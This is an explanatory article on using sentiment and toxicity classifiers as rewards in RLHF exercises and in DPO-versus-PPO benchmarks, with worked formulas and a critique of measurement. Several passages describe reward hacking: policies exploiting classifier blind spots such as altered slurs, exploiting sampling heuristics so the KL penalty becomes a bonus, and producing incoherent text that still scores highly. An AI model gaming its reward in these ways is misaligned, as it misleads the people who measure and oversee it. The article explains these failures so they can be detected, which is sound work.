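# Sentiment and toxicity classifiers as rewards in RLHF tutorials and benchmarks

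## How preference training works and which part a classifier replaces

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it for qualities that people recognise easily but struggle to specify, such as helpfulness or tone. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes it as now one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

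Full RLHF requires annotators, money and an extra neural network, so many tutorials simplify it. In Hugging Face's *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*, a small language model called GPT-2 receives the opening of a real film review from the IMDb website and writes a continuation. A sentiment classifier, a network already trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones, scores the text, and training raises that score. Other exercises use a toxicity classifier instead to make a model's text less offensive, and some research benchmarks do the same. How much these exercises can teach about RLHF depends on which part of the full pipeline the classifier replaces.

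### The pipeline

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the standard process into four stages: supervised fine-tuning, generating preference data, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. Other accounts, such as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), count three because they treat collecting preferences as part of training the reward model. The four-stage count is more useful here because a classifier can replace the people who provide the preferences, the reward model or both.

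Supervised fine-tuning comes first because a freshly pretrained model only continues text. Lambert prompted a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush and then continued with unrelated web text. A post-trained model, Tülu 3 405B, answered in two sentences and stopped. Supervised fine-tuning moves a model toward the second behavior by training it on examples of good answers, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. One copy of the fine-tuned model then becomes the policy, which training continues to change, and a frozen copy becomes the reference model, from which the policy should not drift too far.

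Next, the model writes two or more answers to a prompt, and an annotator picks the best. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) found that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores. Its annotators instead chose among four answers at a time. Most later descriptions and the formulas below use pairs.

The comparisons then train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. To get from choices to numbers one needs an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

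P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two answers to it, and r(x, y) is the reward of answer y. The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The probability is 50% when the two rewards are equal, 88% when y₁'s reward is higher by 2, and 99.3% when it is higher by 5. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction.

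Training the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. For one comparison, with y_w the answer the annotator chose and y_l the one they rejected, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

and training minimises its average over all the comparisons. Suppose the network gives the chosen answer 0.4 and the rejected one 0.9. It has the order wrong, the predicted probability of the observed choice is 38%, and the loss is 0.97. If an update moves the scores to 1.5 and 0.3, the probability rises to 77% and the loss falls to 0.26.

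Reinforcement learning uses the finished reward model. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score does not enter alone. Ziegler and colleagues trained on a penalised reward, which in the notation used here is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

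where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes y after x, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the reference model. If the policy has made an answer three times as likely as it used to be, the logarithm is about 1.1, and the policy pays 1.1β for it. In practice an implementation adds up this log-ratio token by token. Its average over the policy's own outputs is the KL divergence, a measure in nats (units of the natural logarithm) of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The coefficient β sets the price of moving: a large β keeps the policy near its starting point, and a small one lets it chase reward.

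Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for penalizing the policy for moving away from the original model. The penalty keeps some variety in the outputs, and it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. In their tasks of continuing a text in a given style, annotators judged only the style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. This last reason applies fully to a sentiment classifier, which doesn't score coherence.

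According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose 2022 recipe became the template, used roughly 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

### The policy that training aims at

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which makes it possible to work out what a given reward asks for before training anything. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

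π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of those products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one.

Maximising the average of r − β log(π/π_ref) is the same as minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives log(π / [π_ref · exp(r/β)]). The expression in square brackets is π* multiplied by Z(x), so the average equals the KL divergence from π to π*, minus log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so only the KL divergence needs to be minimised. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

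Reinforcement learning is still necessary because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write, and there are far too many to enumerate. PPO and similar algorithms search for π* by sampling, and the policy they produce may be far from π*.

### What a classifier outputs

A sentiment classifier with a single output produces a raw number, called a logit, for the label "positive". This logit is the log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "positive" to the probability of "negative". The logistic function converts it into a probability. Log odds of 0 correspond to 50%, 3 to 95%, and −2 to 12%.

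Many classifiers output two logits, one for each label, and the log odds are the difference between them. If the logit for "positive" is 1.6 and the logit for "negative" is −1.4, the log odds are 3. Using only the "positive" logit as the reward gives 1.6 instead. Toxicity classifiers work the same way, but the designer wants less toxicity, so the reward is the score for "not toxic" or the negative of the toxicity score.

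In this simplified example, the reference model can finish the prefix "I saw this film on Sunday and" in only three ways. The log odds and the reference model's percentages in this table are invented, and the other values are calculated from them using the formulas above.

| Continuation | Log odds | Probability of "positive" | Reference model | Best policy, β = 5 | Best policy, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
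| loved every minute of it | 3 | 95% | 20% | 31% | 74% |
| found it perfectly watchable | 1 | 73% | 50% | 52% | 25% |
| wanted my money back | −2 | 12% | 30% | 17% | 1% |

In the full pipeline, annotators would compare these continuations, and a reward model would estimate the gaps in reward from their choices. If the true gap between the enthusiastic continuation and the lukewarm one were 2, annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model would pick the enthusiastic one 88% of the time. Ten comparisons might split nine to one, giving an estimate of 2.2, or eight to two, giving 1.4. A classifier reward replaces both the comparisons and the reward model. The log-odds column supplies the exact values of r(x, y) in the formula, and the exercise moves directly from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning.

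The reinforcement learning itself is real. At β = 5, the average log odds rise from 0.5 under the reference model to 1.1, with a KL divergence of 0.06 nats from that model. At β = 1, they reach 2.5, with a divergence of 0.77 nats. Under the best policy for β = 1, the penalised reward R is about 1.69 for each of the three continuations, so shifting probability from one to another would not raise the average penalised reward.

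The effect of the reward also depends on whether it is the classifier's probability or its log odds. If the probability were used instead of the log odds, with β still at 1, the enthusiastic continuation would rise only from 20% to 27%, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. A value of β therefore means little without the scale of the reward, and the scale of a classifier's score depends on how the classifier was trained. For a similar reason, Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their learned reward model to mean 0 and variance 1, which kept its scale consistent across training.

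A reward model estimates which of two texts people would prefer, whereas a sentiment classifier estimates whether a review is favourable and can be trained without asking readers which review they liked better. Putting the classifier's log odds into the Bradley–Terry formula can give an 88% preference, but nothing in its training makes that figure match anyone's actual preferences.

### Three uses of a classifier

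Using the score directly as the reward, as above, removes both the comparisons and the reward model.

A classifier can also take the place of the annotator only. A program shows it two continuations and records the one with the higher score as the winner. This is a deterministic label: a continuation with log odds of 3.00 beats one with 2.99 every single time, just as it beats one with −2. Such labels can train a reward model in the way human choices would, and Ziegler and colleagues simulated an annotator like this to test their method before turning to people. The labels can also train the policy with no separate reward model. The method for that, direct preference optimization (DPO), comes from Rafailov and colleagues, who turned the formula for the best policy around to express the reward through the policy:

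r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the normalising term Z(x) cancels. This leaves the reward-model loss with β times the policy's log-ratio in place of the reward r, and minimising it trains the policy directly.

Finally, an experimenter can use a classifier to measure success by scoring the trained policy's outputs and reporting the average. This use is independent of the other two, so an experimenter could train on human comparisons and measure with a classifier, or train on a classifier and ask people to judge the results. But a single classifier often fills several roles, and in the film-review experiment of Rafailov and colleagues it filled all three. Anyone judging a result needs to know which roles the classifier had, because a higher score means something different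 when the policy was trained to raise that score.

### What the classifier reward leaves out

Four features of preference training disappear when the score itself is the reward.

The learned reward model is the most obvious source of error. It is fitted to a limited number of comparisons, so it will score some outputs wrongly, and a policy trained to maximize its scores may learn to exploit those errors.

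Label noise is random error in the comparisons. For example, an annotator might answer the same question differently on another day. The Bradley–Terry model allows for some of this noise by predicting probabilities rather than certainties. A fixed classifier, by contrast, always gives the same text the same score.

Annotators disagree because people's preferences differ in stable ways. A single score per text cannot represent these differences, and averaging over more labels does not remove them.

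Noise and disagreement can produce identical preference data. Suppose ten people each compare a gushing review with a dry but warm one, and seven choose the gushing one. All ten might lean slightly towards gushing, each choosing it about 70% of the time, or seven might always prefer gushing and three always prefer dry. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to the seven-to-three tally gives the same reward gap in both cases, log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Asking each person the same question ten more times would distinguish the two, because each person's answers would scatter around seven to three if the split came from noise, but would be the same all ten times if it came from disagreement. In the case of disagreement, a policy trained to gush would keep failing the three who prefer dry reviews, however many labels the experimenter collected.

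Preferences are intransitive when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Neither a classifier nor a Bradley–Terry reward model can reproduce this cycle with its scores, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

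## Running the sentiment and toxicity exercises

The film-review exercise and a similar one for toxicity come from TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), an open-source library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Both exercises can run on a single graphics processor (GPU), which is much of their appeal.

### The film-review exercise

The starting model is the smallest GPT-2, trained for one extra pass on IMDb reviews as a substitute for supervised fine-tuning. The classifier is a version of DistilBERT, a compact text model, also trained on IMDb reviews.

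Hugging Face takes its prompts from 24,895 real film reviews. Prompts have 2 to 7 tokens and continuations have 4 to 15. The settings list maximums of 8 and 16, but the function that draws the lengths excludes its upper limit. Together, a prompt and its continuation average about 14 tokens, which is enough to say whether a film is good but not to explain why.

The classifier reads the prompt and the continuation together and returns one logit for "negative" and one for "positive". The reward is the "positive" logit. The sentence "this movie was really good!!" gets 2.56, and the same sentence with "bad" instead of "good" gets −2.73. Training runs through 79 batches of 256 continuations, about 20,000 in all, and takes roughly two hours on a V100, an older data-centre GPU.

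Hugging Face then compared the trained policy with the reference model on 16 prompts. The mean reward rose from 0.16 to 1.69 and the median from −0.55 to 2.48, so about half of the new texts scored close to "this movie was really good!!" or higher. The mean was well below the median because a few texts still scored badly. Sixteen texts are enough to show that the training had an effect, but too few to tell whether one version of the exercise works better than another.

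### How PPO uses the score

PPO adjusts the probabilities of individual tokens. A small extra output layer on the policy, called the value head, predicts how much reward an unfinished text will receive. PPO makes the tokens that led to an outcome more likely if it beats the prediction (a positive advantage) and less likely if it falls short (a negative advantage).

The algorithm makes four passes over each batch, so it needs some protection against learning too much from the same 256 texts. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the text, and let A be its advantage. For each token PPO maximises

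min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

where clip replaces any value outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest limit. Suppose a token had a probability of 10% and a positive advantage. Raising the probability to 12% increases the objective, but going beyond 12% adds nothing. For a token with a negative advantage, there is nothing to gain from going below 8%.

Clipping limits the change in one batch. The KL penalty limits the total change over all of them. The exercise starts with β = 0.2. Suppose a continuation scores 2.0 and the logarithm of its probability ratio, policy to reference model, is 6. The penalised reward is

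2.0 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.8

A log ratio of 6 means the policy is about 400 times as likely as the reference model to write this continuation. A continuation that scores only 1.0 but is equally likely under both models has a penalised reward of 1.0 and is the better choice.

The coefficient β does not stay at 0.2. As Weights & Biases' *Transformer Reinforcement Learning* explains in its account of the run, the code adjusts β to steer the divergence towards a chosen target, here 6 nats per continuation. After each batch, TRL's controller applies

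β ← β × (1 + e × 256/10,000)

where e is the relative distance from the target, (KL/6 − 1), limited to between −0.2 and 0.2. The 256 is the batch size, and the 10,000 is a setting called the horizon. One batch can therefore change β by at most about 0.5%. Even if the divergence stayed far too high throughout, 79 batches would lift β only from 0.2 to about 0.3.

Hugging Face notes that the run ended before the divergence reached its target of 6, and that reaching it would take longer training or a higher initial coefficient. Both changes would increase the penalty, so the divergence was presumably still above the target. Anyone who copies these settings should check the measured divergence in the logs rather than assume it equals the target.

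### Logit or probability

If a classifier gives two texts log odds of 4 and 6, their probabilities are 0.982 and 0.998. The second text's reward is 2 points higher than the first's when the reward is the log odds, but 0.016 higher when it is the probability.

Under the formula for the best policy, with β = 0.2, a gap of 2 makes the second text about 22,000 times more likely relative to the first, while a gap of 0.016 makes it 1.08 times more likely. A reader would probably call both texts glowing reviews, but using log odds as the reward still strongly favours the second. This pressure towards more emphatic praise has no natural limit.

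Using probability as the reward removes that pressure, but it weakens the signal at the bottom of the scale as well as the top. Moving a scathing text from log odds of −6 to −4 also raises the probability by only 0.016, so a policy that starts out very negative receives little reward for its first improvements.

*PPO-GPT2-IMDB*, a 2026 rerun of the film exercise by Hugging Face user sarimahsan101, used the probability of positive sentiment as the reward. The mean rose from 0.375 to 0.981. The lowest score rose from 0.004 to 0.897, while the highest rose only from 0.994 to 0.996. Nearly all of the improvement came from texts that started out negative or lukewarm, as expected when the reward cannot exceed 1.

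The rerun kept the initial β of 0.2 and the target of 6, although its reward was on a much smaller scale, so the penalty was far stricter relative to the reward. At β = 0.2, the rerun's mean gain of 0.61 offsets the penalty for a divergence of at most 3 nats. The gain of 1.53 in Hugging Face's original run offsets the penalty for up to 7.6 nats.

The original exercise uses the "positive" logit alone as the reward, but a classifier with two outputs learns from the difference between them, so nothing fixes the level of either one. If two texts both have a "positive" logit of 3, but the "negative" logit is −3 for one and 2 for the other, they earn the same reward even though the classifier's probabilities of "positive" are 0.998 and 0.731. Subtracting the "negative" logit from the "positive" one fixes this and takes one line of code.

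### The detoxification exercise

Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO* applies the same method to toxicity, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of roughly 100,000 sentence openings from web text, each with a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The exercise keeps only prompts that score above 0.3.

The filter is there because ordinary models rarely write anything the classifier scores as toxic. On a sample of prompts, Hugging Face measured mean toxicity of 0.008 to 0.020 for four small models. If nearly every continuation is harmless, nearly every reward is the same and PPO has little to learn from. Provocative prompts produce more toxic continuations, so the rewards vary more. For the same reason, Hugging Face chose GPT-Neo 125M, the most toxic of the four, as its smallest model. It used 10 to 15 tokens of each prompt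 because longer prompts also produced more toxic text.

The reward comes from a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, that Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues released in *LFTW R4 Target* to detect hate speech, which is narrower than toxicity. Hugging Face's *Measurement Card for Toxicity* lists the classifier's definition of hate speech as abuse aimed at group characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation. By that definition, "he is a douchebag" should get a low score, because it insults one man without mentioning a group. The classifier gives it 0.856, compared with 0.0002 for "She went to the library". The reward therefore doesn't match the stated definition or any other precise definition of toxicity, and the only way to learn what it does measure is to test it on examples.

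Hugging Face tried using the probability of "neutral", the logarithm of the toxicity score and the raw "neutral" logit as the reward. Training went most smoothly with the raw logit, but that doesn't show which of the three produces the best text.

To fit the largest model, GPT-J 6B, on one 40-gigabyte GPU, Hugging Face stored its weights in 16 bits instead of 32 and shared the lower layers between the policy and the reference model. The shared layers have to stay frozen, so training can change only the policy's layers above them.

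### How large the reductions are

To test the results, Hugging Face gave each model toxic comments from a different dataset, wiki_toxic, and had it write 30 more tokens. It reported the mean and standard deviation of the toxicity scores for 400 samples per model. The last two columns here are calculated from those figures.

| Model | Mean before | Mean after | Reduction | Standard error of the reduction |
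|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.163 | 0.115 | 0.048 | 0.020 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.188 | 0.092 | 0.097 | 0.019 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.170 | 0.151 | 0.019 | 0.021 |

The standard error indicates how far the reduction would typically move if someone drew another 400 samples. For GPT-J the standard deviations were 0.3033 before training and 0.2798 after it. Treating all samples as independent gives

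√((0.3033² + 0.2798²) / 400) ≈ 0.021

GPT-J's measured toxicity fell by 0.019, but an approximate 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.059 to a rise of 0.022, so these figures don't show that the training made the model any less toxic. The middle model's reduction is about five standard errors, which is clearly not due to sampling chance. The smallest model's is about two and a half, which is decent evidence of a real reduction.

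Treating the samples as independent is a simplification. If both versions of the model continued the same 400 comments, comparing them comment by comment could give a smaller standard error, but this requires the individual scores. A gap of 0.019 would be two standard errors from zero with about 1,900 independent samples per model. Even a narrower interval would describe only this trained copy of GPT-J, and a second training run might give a different result.

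Hugging Face calls the results "quite promising" but acknowledges that the gap is less clear for GPT-J. It suggests larger mini-batches and fewer shared layers. Sharing fewer layers seems a plausible fix, given how much of the model stayed frozen, but the published results don't test it.

### The same recipe elsewhere

A lab from a generative AI course uses the same hate-speech classifier with FLAN-T5, a Google model trained to follow instructions. The model summarises conversations. To save memory, the lab trains only small added matrices, with about 1.4% as many parameters as the model. It runs PPO for roughly ten steps of 16 examples each, which takes about 20 minutes. The reward is the "not hate" logit for the conversation and the summary together, although the policy writes only the summary. A nasty conversation can therefore lower the reward for a polite summary.

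The instructor admits that the conversations are not very toxic to begin with, so the improvement is modest. He also warns that it is easy to reward the wrong label, because this classifier lists "not hate" first and "hate" second, while many others put the desirable label second. A student who copies code from another project and uses the wrong position will train the model to be more hateful, and the logged reward will still rise as it would in a correct run.

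A second library, trlX, has its own version of the film-review task. trlX's *Examples* describes PPO on the score of a classifier trained on IMDb, and two methods that need no classifier. One is supervised fine-tuning on only the positive reviews. The other, implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), learns from the existing reviews and their labels, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The supervised version is a useful baseline because if its text is just as favourable, the reinforcement learning has added little.

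### One classifier as reward and metric

The FLAN-T5 lab uses the same classifier to supply the reward and to measure toxicity before and after training. Anyone who pairs TRL's detoxification reward with the default toxicity metric in "evaluate", Hugging Face's library of metrics, also uses one classifier for both, because the metric's Hugging Face card lists the same RoBERTa hate-speech model as its default.

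A metric that shares the reward classifier's mistakes cannot distinguish real improvement from exploitation of those mistakes. Suppose the policy produces a slur with one letter changed, and the classifier misses it. Training makes the altered slur more common because it earns a good reward. The metric misses it too, so measured toxicity falls even though a person reading the output would see no improvement.

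TRL's own results may avoid this problem but have a different one. An evaluation script by younesbelkada (2023), in *evaluate the toxicity of detoxified models*, uses the same settings as Hugging Face's published test: toxic comments from wiki_toxic, 400 samples and 30 new tokens. However, it loads a classifier that the Danish language project DaNLP trained to detect offensive comments, instead of the default one. DaNLP's *Hate Speech Detection* lists the classifier's training data as Facebook comments.

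Using a separate classifier is the right idea, but this one seems to work poorly on English. In the examples on the Hugging Face metric card, it scores "she went to the library" at 0.0176 and "he is a douchebag" at 0.0203. The default classifier's scores for the same two sentences differ by more than 0.85.

It is not certain that this version of the script produced the published table, but its code is internally consistent. The script loads a modified copy of Hugging Face's *Toxicity detection measurement*, which looks for the label "offensive" by default. The Danish classifier uses that label, while the RoBERTa model's is "hate". If the Danish classifier did produce the table, even the solid reduction for GPT-Neo 2.7B is a reduction in something other than English toxicity. Rescoring the models' outputs with a good English classifier would take little work and would show whether English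 toxicity fell.

A different English classifier is a better check than either of these, but it may share the first one's errors. Hanu warns that *Detoxify*, a widely downloaded family of toxicity classifiers, is likely to label a comment containing swear words as toxic whatever its tone, even if the author is joking about themselves. Other classifiers could easily make the same error. If they do, a policy that has only stopped swearing would get low toxicity scores from all of them.

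### How a run goes wrong

A model that repeats the same praise after every prompt may be optimizing its objective correctly. Suppose the reference model writes a certain gushing phrase once in 10,000 continuations, and the phrase scores 3 while everything else scores 0. At β = 0.2, the formula for the best policy multiplies the phrase's weight by exp(15), about 3.3 million, so the phrase makes up 99.7% of the policy's continuations. At β = 1, the factor is only about 20, and the phrase makes up 0.2%.

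So repetition doesn't necessarily mean there is a bug. In this example, the best policy at β = 0.2 has a divergence of about 9 nats, so a controller with a target of 6 nats would raise β and restore some variety, given enough time. The arithmetic for the film exercise showed that 79 batches may not be enough.

Training can also collapse abruptly. In the detoxification runs, Hugging Face found that the largest models were hard to train and could easily collapse if the learning rate, the size of each update, was too high. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation recommends watching the ratio ρ for this. Its average should stay near 1.0, and values such as 2.0 or 0.1 mean that the policy is changing too drastically between updates. The documentation also lists the entropy of the policy's output, which measures how varied the output is. A sharp fall in entropy while the score rises is a typical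 sign that the policy is settling on a few phrases.

A third failure comes from the way the code samples text. Weights & Biases report that PPO exploited text-generation heuristics in Hugging Face's software during work on the film exercise. Many programs exclude very unlikely tokens or prevent the model from stopping before a minimum length. These rules usually improve the text, but they invalidate the penalty, because the average log ratio is a KL divergence only if the text is sampled from the policy's own probabilities. Otherwise the average can turn negative, and the penalty becomes a bonus. At β = 0.2, an average log ratio of −10 adds 2 points to the reward, as much as the reward for a strongly positive review. The film exercise therefore runs without these rules, and a negative divergence in the logs is a reason to stop the run.

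None of these warning signs reveals text that is fluent and varied but wrong. In sarimahsan101's rerun, the model completed the prompt "I would not recommend this movie because" with "it is entertaining, suspenseful and a fun ride!" The result makes no sense, but it scored highly because the classifier does not measure coherence. The rerun used probability as the reward, which is capped at 1, and the cap did not prevent this either.

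Hugging Face calls the penalised reward the ultimate objective of training and tells users it should keep going up. Checking this is a good way to find programming errors. But even when the optimiser works correctly, the reward also goes up when the policy repeats itself, contradicts its prompt or maximises the wrong label. Researchers call it over-optimisation when further training raises the score but lowers the quality it is meant to measure. The score alone cannot reveal this. Reading 50 outputs from the start, middle and end of training takes a few minutes and catches most of these problems.

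### What human raters and dialect tests found

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) compared toxicity classifiers with human judgement before these tutorials became common. It found that simple methods could reduce automatic toxicity scores considerably. After strong detoxification, however, human raters often disagreed with the classifier about the texts it still scored as highly toxic. Lowering the score further therefore meant removing text that people did not find toxic. The detoxified models also became worse at modelling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects.

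Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that detoxification hurt models' predictions of African American English more than their predictions of white-aligned English. They traced this to accidental correlations in toxicity datasets, where harmless features of a dialect and mentions of minority groups often appear in comments labelled toxic.

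Both studies are from 2021 and tested older models and other detoxification methods, such as filtering the training data or steering the model while it writes, not PPO with a classifier reward. The mechanism should still carry over, because reinforcement learning amplifies whatever bias the classifier has. Suppose adding the word "gay" to a harmless sentence lowers its "neutral" logit by 0.5. At β = 0.2, the best policy makes that sentence exp(2.5), or about 12, times rarer relative to the version without the word. A bias that a content moderator might never notice would then sharply reduce how often the model uses the word.

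Faal and Schmitt (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, tried to correct this in the classifier itself. They trained a toxicity classifier on 1.8 million online comments to also predict which genders, religions, ethnic groups and sexual orientations a comment mentions. The idea is that a network trained to recognise identities separately is less likely to classify a comment as toxic because it mentions one. They then used this classifier to reward a small GPT-2. They report less toxicity than earlier methods achieved and less unintended bias towards these groups.

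Those results are promising, but they come from automatic metrics, and readers may not agree with them. In its exercise, Hugging Face acknowledges reports of bias in toxicity classifiers and recommends comparing the fairness and diversity of detoxified models' output before anyone uses the models. A student can make a first check in an hour by writing 20 pairs of harmless sentences that differ only in the group they mention, scoring them all, and seeing whether the reward changes.

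### The exercises in 2026

TRL now keeps PPO, the method these exercises teach, in a module for experimental code. Hugging Face's *Experimental* warns that anything in that module may change or disappear in any release. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), which announced the library's first stable major version on 31 March, lists trainers for supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reward modelling and two newer reinforcement learning methods, RLOO and GRPO, as the stable core.

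The choice of examples has also changed. Of the 45 entries in Hugging Face's *Examples*, one is about sentiment and none is about toxicity. Nine have "math" in their names, and five teach models to play games such as Wordle, Sudoku and 2048. Others train models to use a web browser, query a database or write code.

These newer exercises resemble the old ones in how they supply the reward. Hugging Face notes that for mathematics, code and tool use, the reward often comes from a program that checks the answer rather than from a learned reward model. A sentiment classifier has the same role in the training loop, so in that respect the film-review exercise is better preparation for this kind of training than for RLHF. However, a program that compares a number with the correct answer to a sum is almost always right, while a classifier can misjudge a review in ways that a policy can learn to exploit.

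Anyone who wants to train for positive sentiment with the surviving sentiment example, ppo_sentiment, has to supply a trained scorer. The PPO trainer's configuration in Hugging Face's documentation sets the default reward model to Pythia-160M, a language model that was never trained to judge sentiment. When the software loads such a model as a scorer, it adds an output layer with random weights, so the scores are meaningless. The documentation's sample command similarly uses the larger Pythia-1B as both the policy and the reward model, which Hugging Face calls a "dummy reward model" for checking that the trainer runs.

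The old notebook also needs changes to work with the current trainer. Its training loop computed the rewards and passed them to PPO as a list of numbers, so any classifier would work. The current trainer requires a reward model and computes the scores internally. This may be why sarimahsan101's 2026 rerun used an older release of TRL, 0.11.4. Pinning that version is probably the easiest way to repeat the film-review exercise as Hugging Face designed it.

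Hugging Face checks its current PPO code on another task, summarising Reddit posts, with a reward model trained for that purpose. The language model GPT-4o mini judged the summaries and preferred those of the PPO-trained model 64.7% of the time, against 33.0% for the model with only supervised fine-tuning. An AI judge has its own biases, but this one did not supply the reward, so the policy could not learn its particular mistakes during training.

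## Reading benchmarks that treat a classifier as the true reward

Researchers also use the film-review task to compare training algorithms. They treat the sentiment classifier as the true reward, so a text is by definition as good as its score. Then they test which algorithm raises the score most for a given amount of drift from the reference model. They usually present the results in a graph called the reward–KL frontier.

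### The reward–KL frontier

Each point on the graph is one policy. The horizontal axis shows its KL divergence from the reference model, and the vertical axis shows the average reward of the texts it generates for a set of test prompts. Reward alone is a poor way to compare policies, because the run with the weakest KL penalty would usually score highest.

The formula for the best policy gives the highest average reward that any policy can reach at each divergence. For the three continuations in the earlier worked example, from "loved every minute of it" to "wanted my money back", the limits are:

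| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | Average log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.5 |
| Best policy, β = 5 | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| Best policy, β = 1.4 | 0.50 | 2.1 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.77 | 2.5 |
| Best policy, β = 0.2 | 1.61 | 3.0 |

Reward rises fastest over the first small moves away from the reference model, and then the curve flattens. Its slope at any point equals β, so near the row for β = 1 an extra 0.1 nats adds about 0.1 points of log odds.

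Suppose a training run ends with a policy that writes the enthusiastic continuation 60% of the time, the lukewarm one 10% and the complaint 30%. Its average log odds are 1.3, at a divergence of 0.50 nats. The best policy at that divergence reaches 2.1. This policy scores lower because training moved probability to the enthusiastic continuation from the lukewarm one and did not reduce the probability of the complaint.

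To draw a frontier for a real algorithm, a researcher runs it several times with different values of β or different KL targets (a sweep) and plots each resulting policy's reward against its KL divergence. One algorithm beats another if its policies get higher reward at the same divergence.

Estimating the horizontal position takes only the probabilities that the two models assign to the policy's texts, but the vertical position requires the true reward of every new text the policy writes. Nobody has a function that computes this reward for summaries or chat answers, and a learned reward model only estimates it. Rafailov and colleagues give this as their reason for plotting a frontier only for film reviews. On their other tasks, they had GPT-4 compare outputs.

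### DPO against PPO on film reviews

The best-known frontier of this kind supports the claim that DPO optimises better than PPO. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb reviews and used a large RoBERTa sentiment classifier as the true reward. They chose larger models than are usual for this exercise because the default ones wrote poor text and gave somewhat inaccurate rewards. If a classifier's score were the true reward by definition, it couldn't be inaccurate, so even here the classifier was a proxy for a reader's opinion.

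The fine-tuned model generated four completions for each of 25,000 review openings of 2 to 8 tokens. Each set of four gives six pairs, for a total of 150,000 comparisons. The classifier's probability of "positive" decided every pair, so the labels were deterministic, which affects what the DPO loss trains the policy to do. Since all six labels for an opening come from the same score, they contain no more information than a single ranking of the four completions.

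DPO trained the model directly on these pairs. For one version of PPO, Rafailov and colleagues first fitted a reward model to the same pairs. Another version, PPO-GT (for "ground truth"), used the classifier's own score for each generated text as the reward. They ran PPO-GT with both an off-the-shelf implementation and their own, which normalised the rewards and had better-tuned settings. The remaining methods were supervised fine-tuning on the winning texts and "unlikelihood" training, which raises the probability of winners and lowers that of losers.

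The sweep had 22 runs. DPO used β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and PPO used KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats. Rafailov and colleagues measured reward and divergence after every 100 training steps, so each run gives many points on the graph. DPO reached a higher reward than every other method, including PPO-GT, at every divergence.

PPO-GT's result is the surprising one because PPO-GT was trained on the exact score of each text it wrote, while DPO was trained only on which of two older texts had won. Missing information therefore can't explain PPO-GT's lower reward. The formula limits the reward any policy can reach at a given divergence, so if DPO's points are above PPO-GT's at the same divergence, PPO-GT must have fallen short of that limit. The cause is the algorithm, its implementation or its settings. If the true reward had been unknown, a flawed reward model would have been an equally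 good explanation.

It is less clear how far the result generalises. Four settings each for DPO, unlikelihood and three versions of PPO account for 20 of the 22 runs, which suggests one run per setting, so the graph shows little about how much a repeat would differ. Better tuning of PPO could also narrow the gap. It is safer to conclude that DPO beat these two implementations of PPO on this task than that DPO is the better optimiser.

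The experiment can't show that people would prefer DPO's reviews, because nobody read them as part of the comparison. It also can't show how DPO performs with mistaken or conflicting labels, because the labels always agreed with the reward used to score the result.

DPO's lead over PPO was much smaller in the same paper's summarisation experiment, which used human preference data. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary 58% of the time, and two people judging the same pair agreed 65% of the time. The two experiments also used different tasks and models, so the source of the labels may not fully explain the smaller lead. Still, the 58% result is a better guide than the film-review graph for choosing an algorithm for human preferences.

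### The film-review task in GRUE

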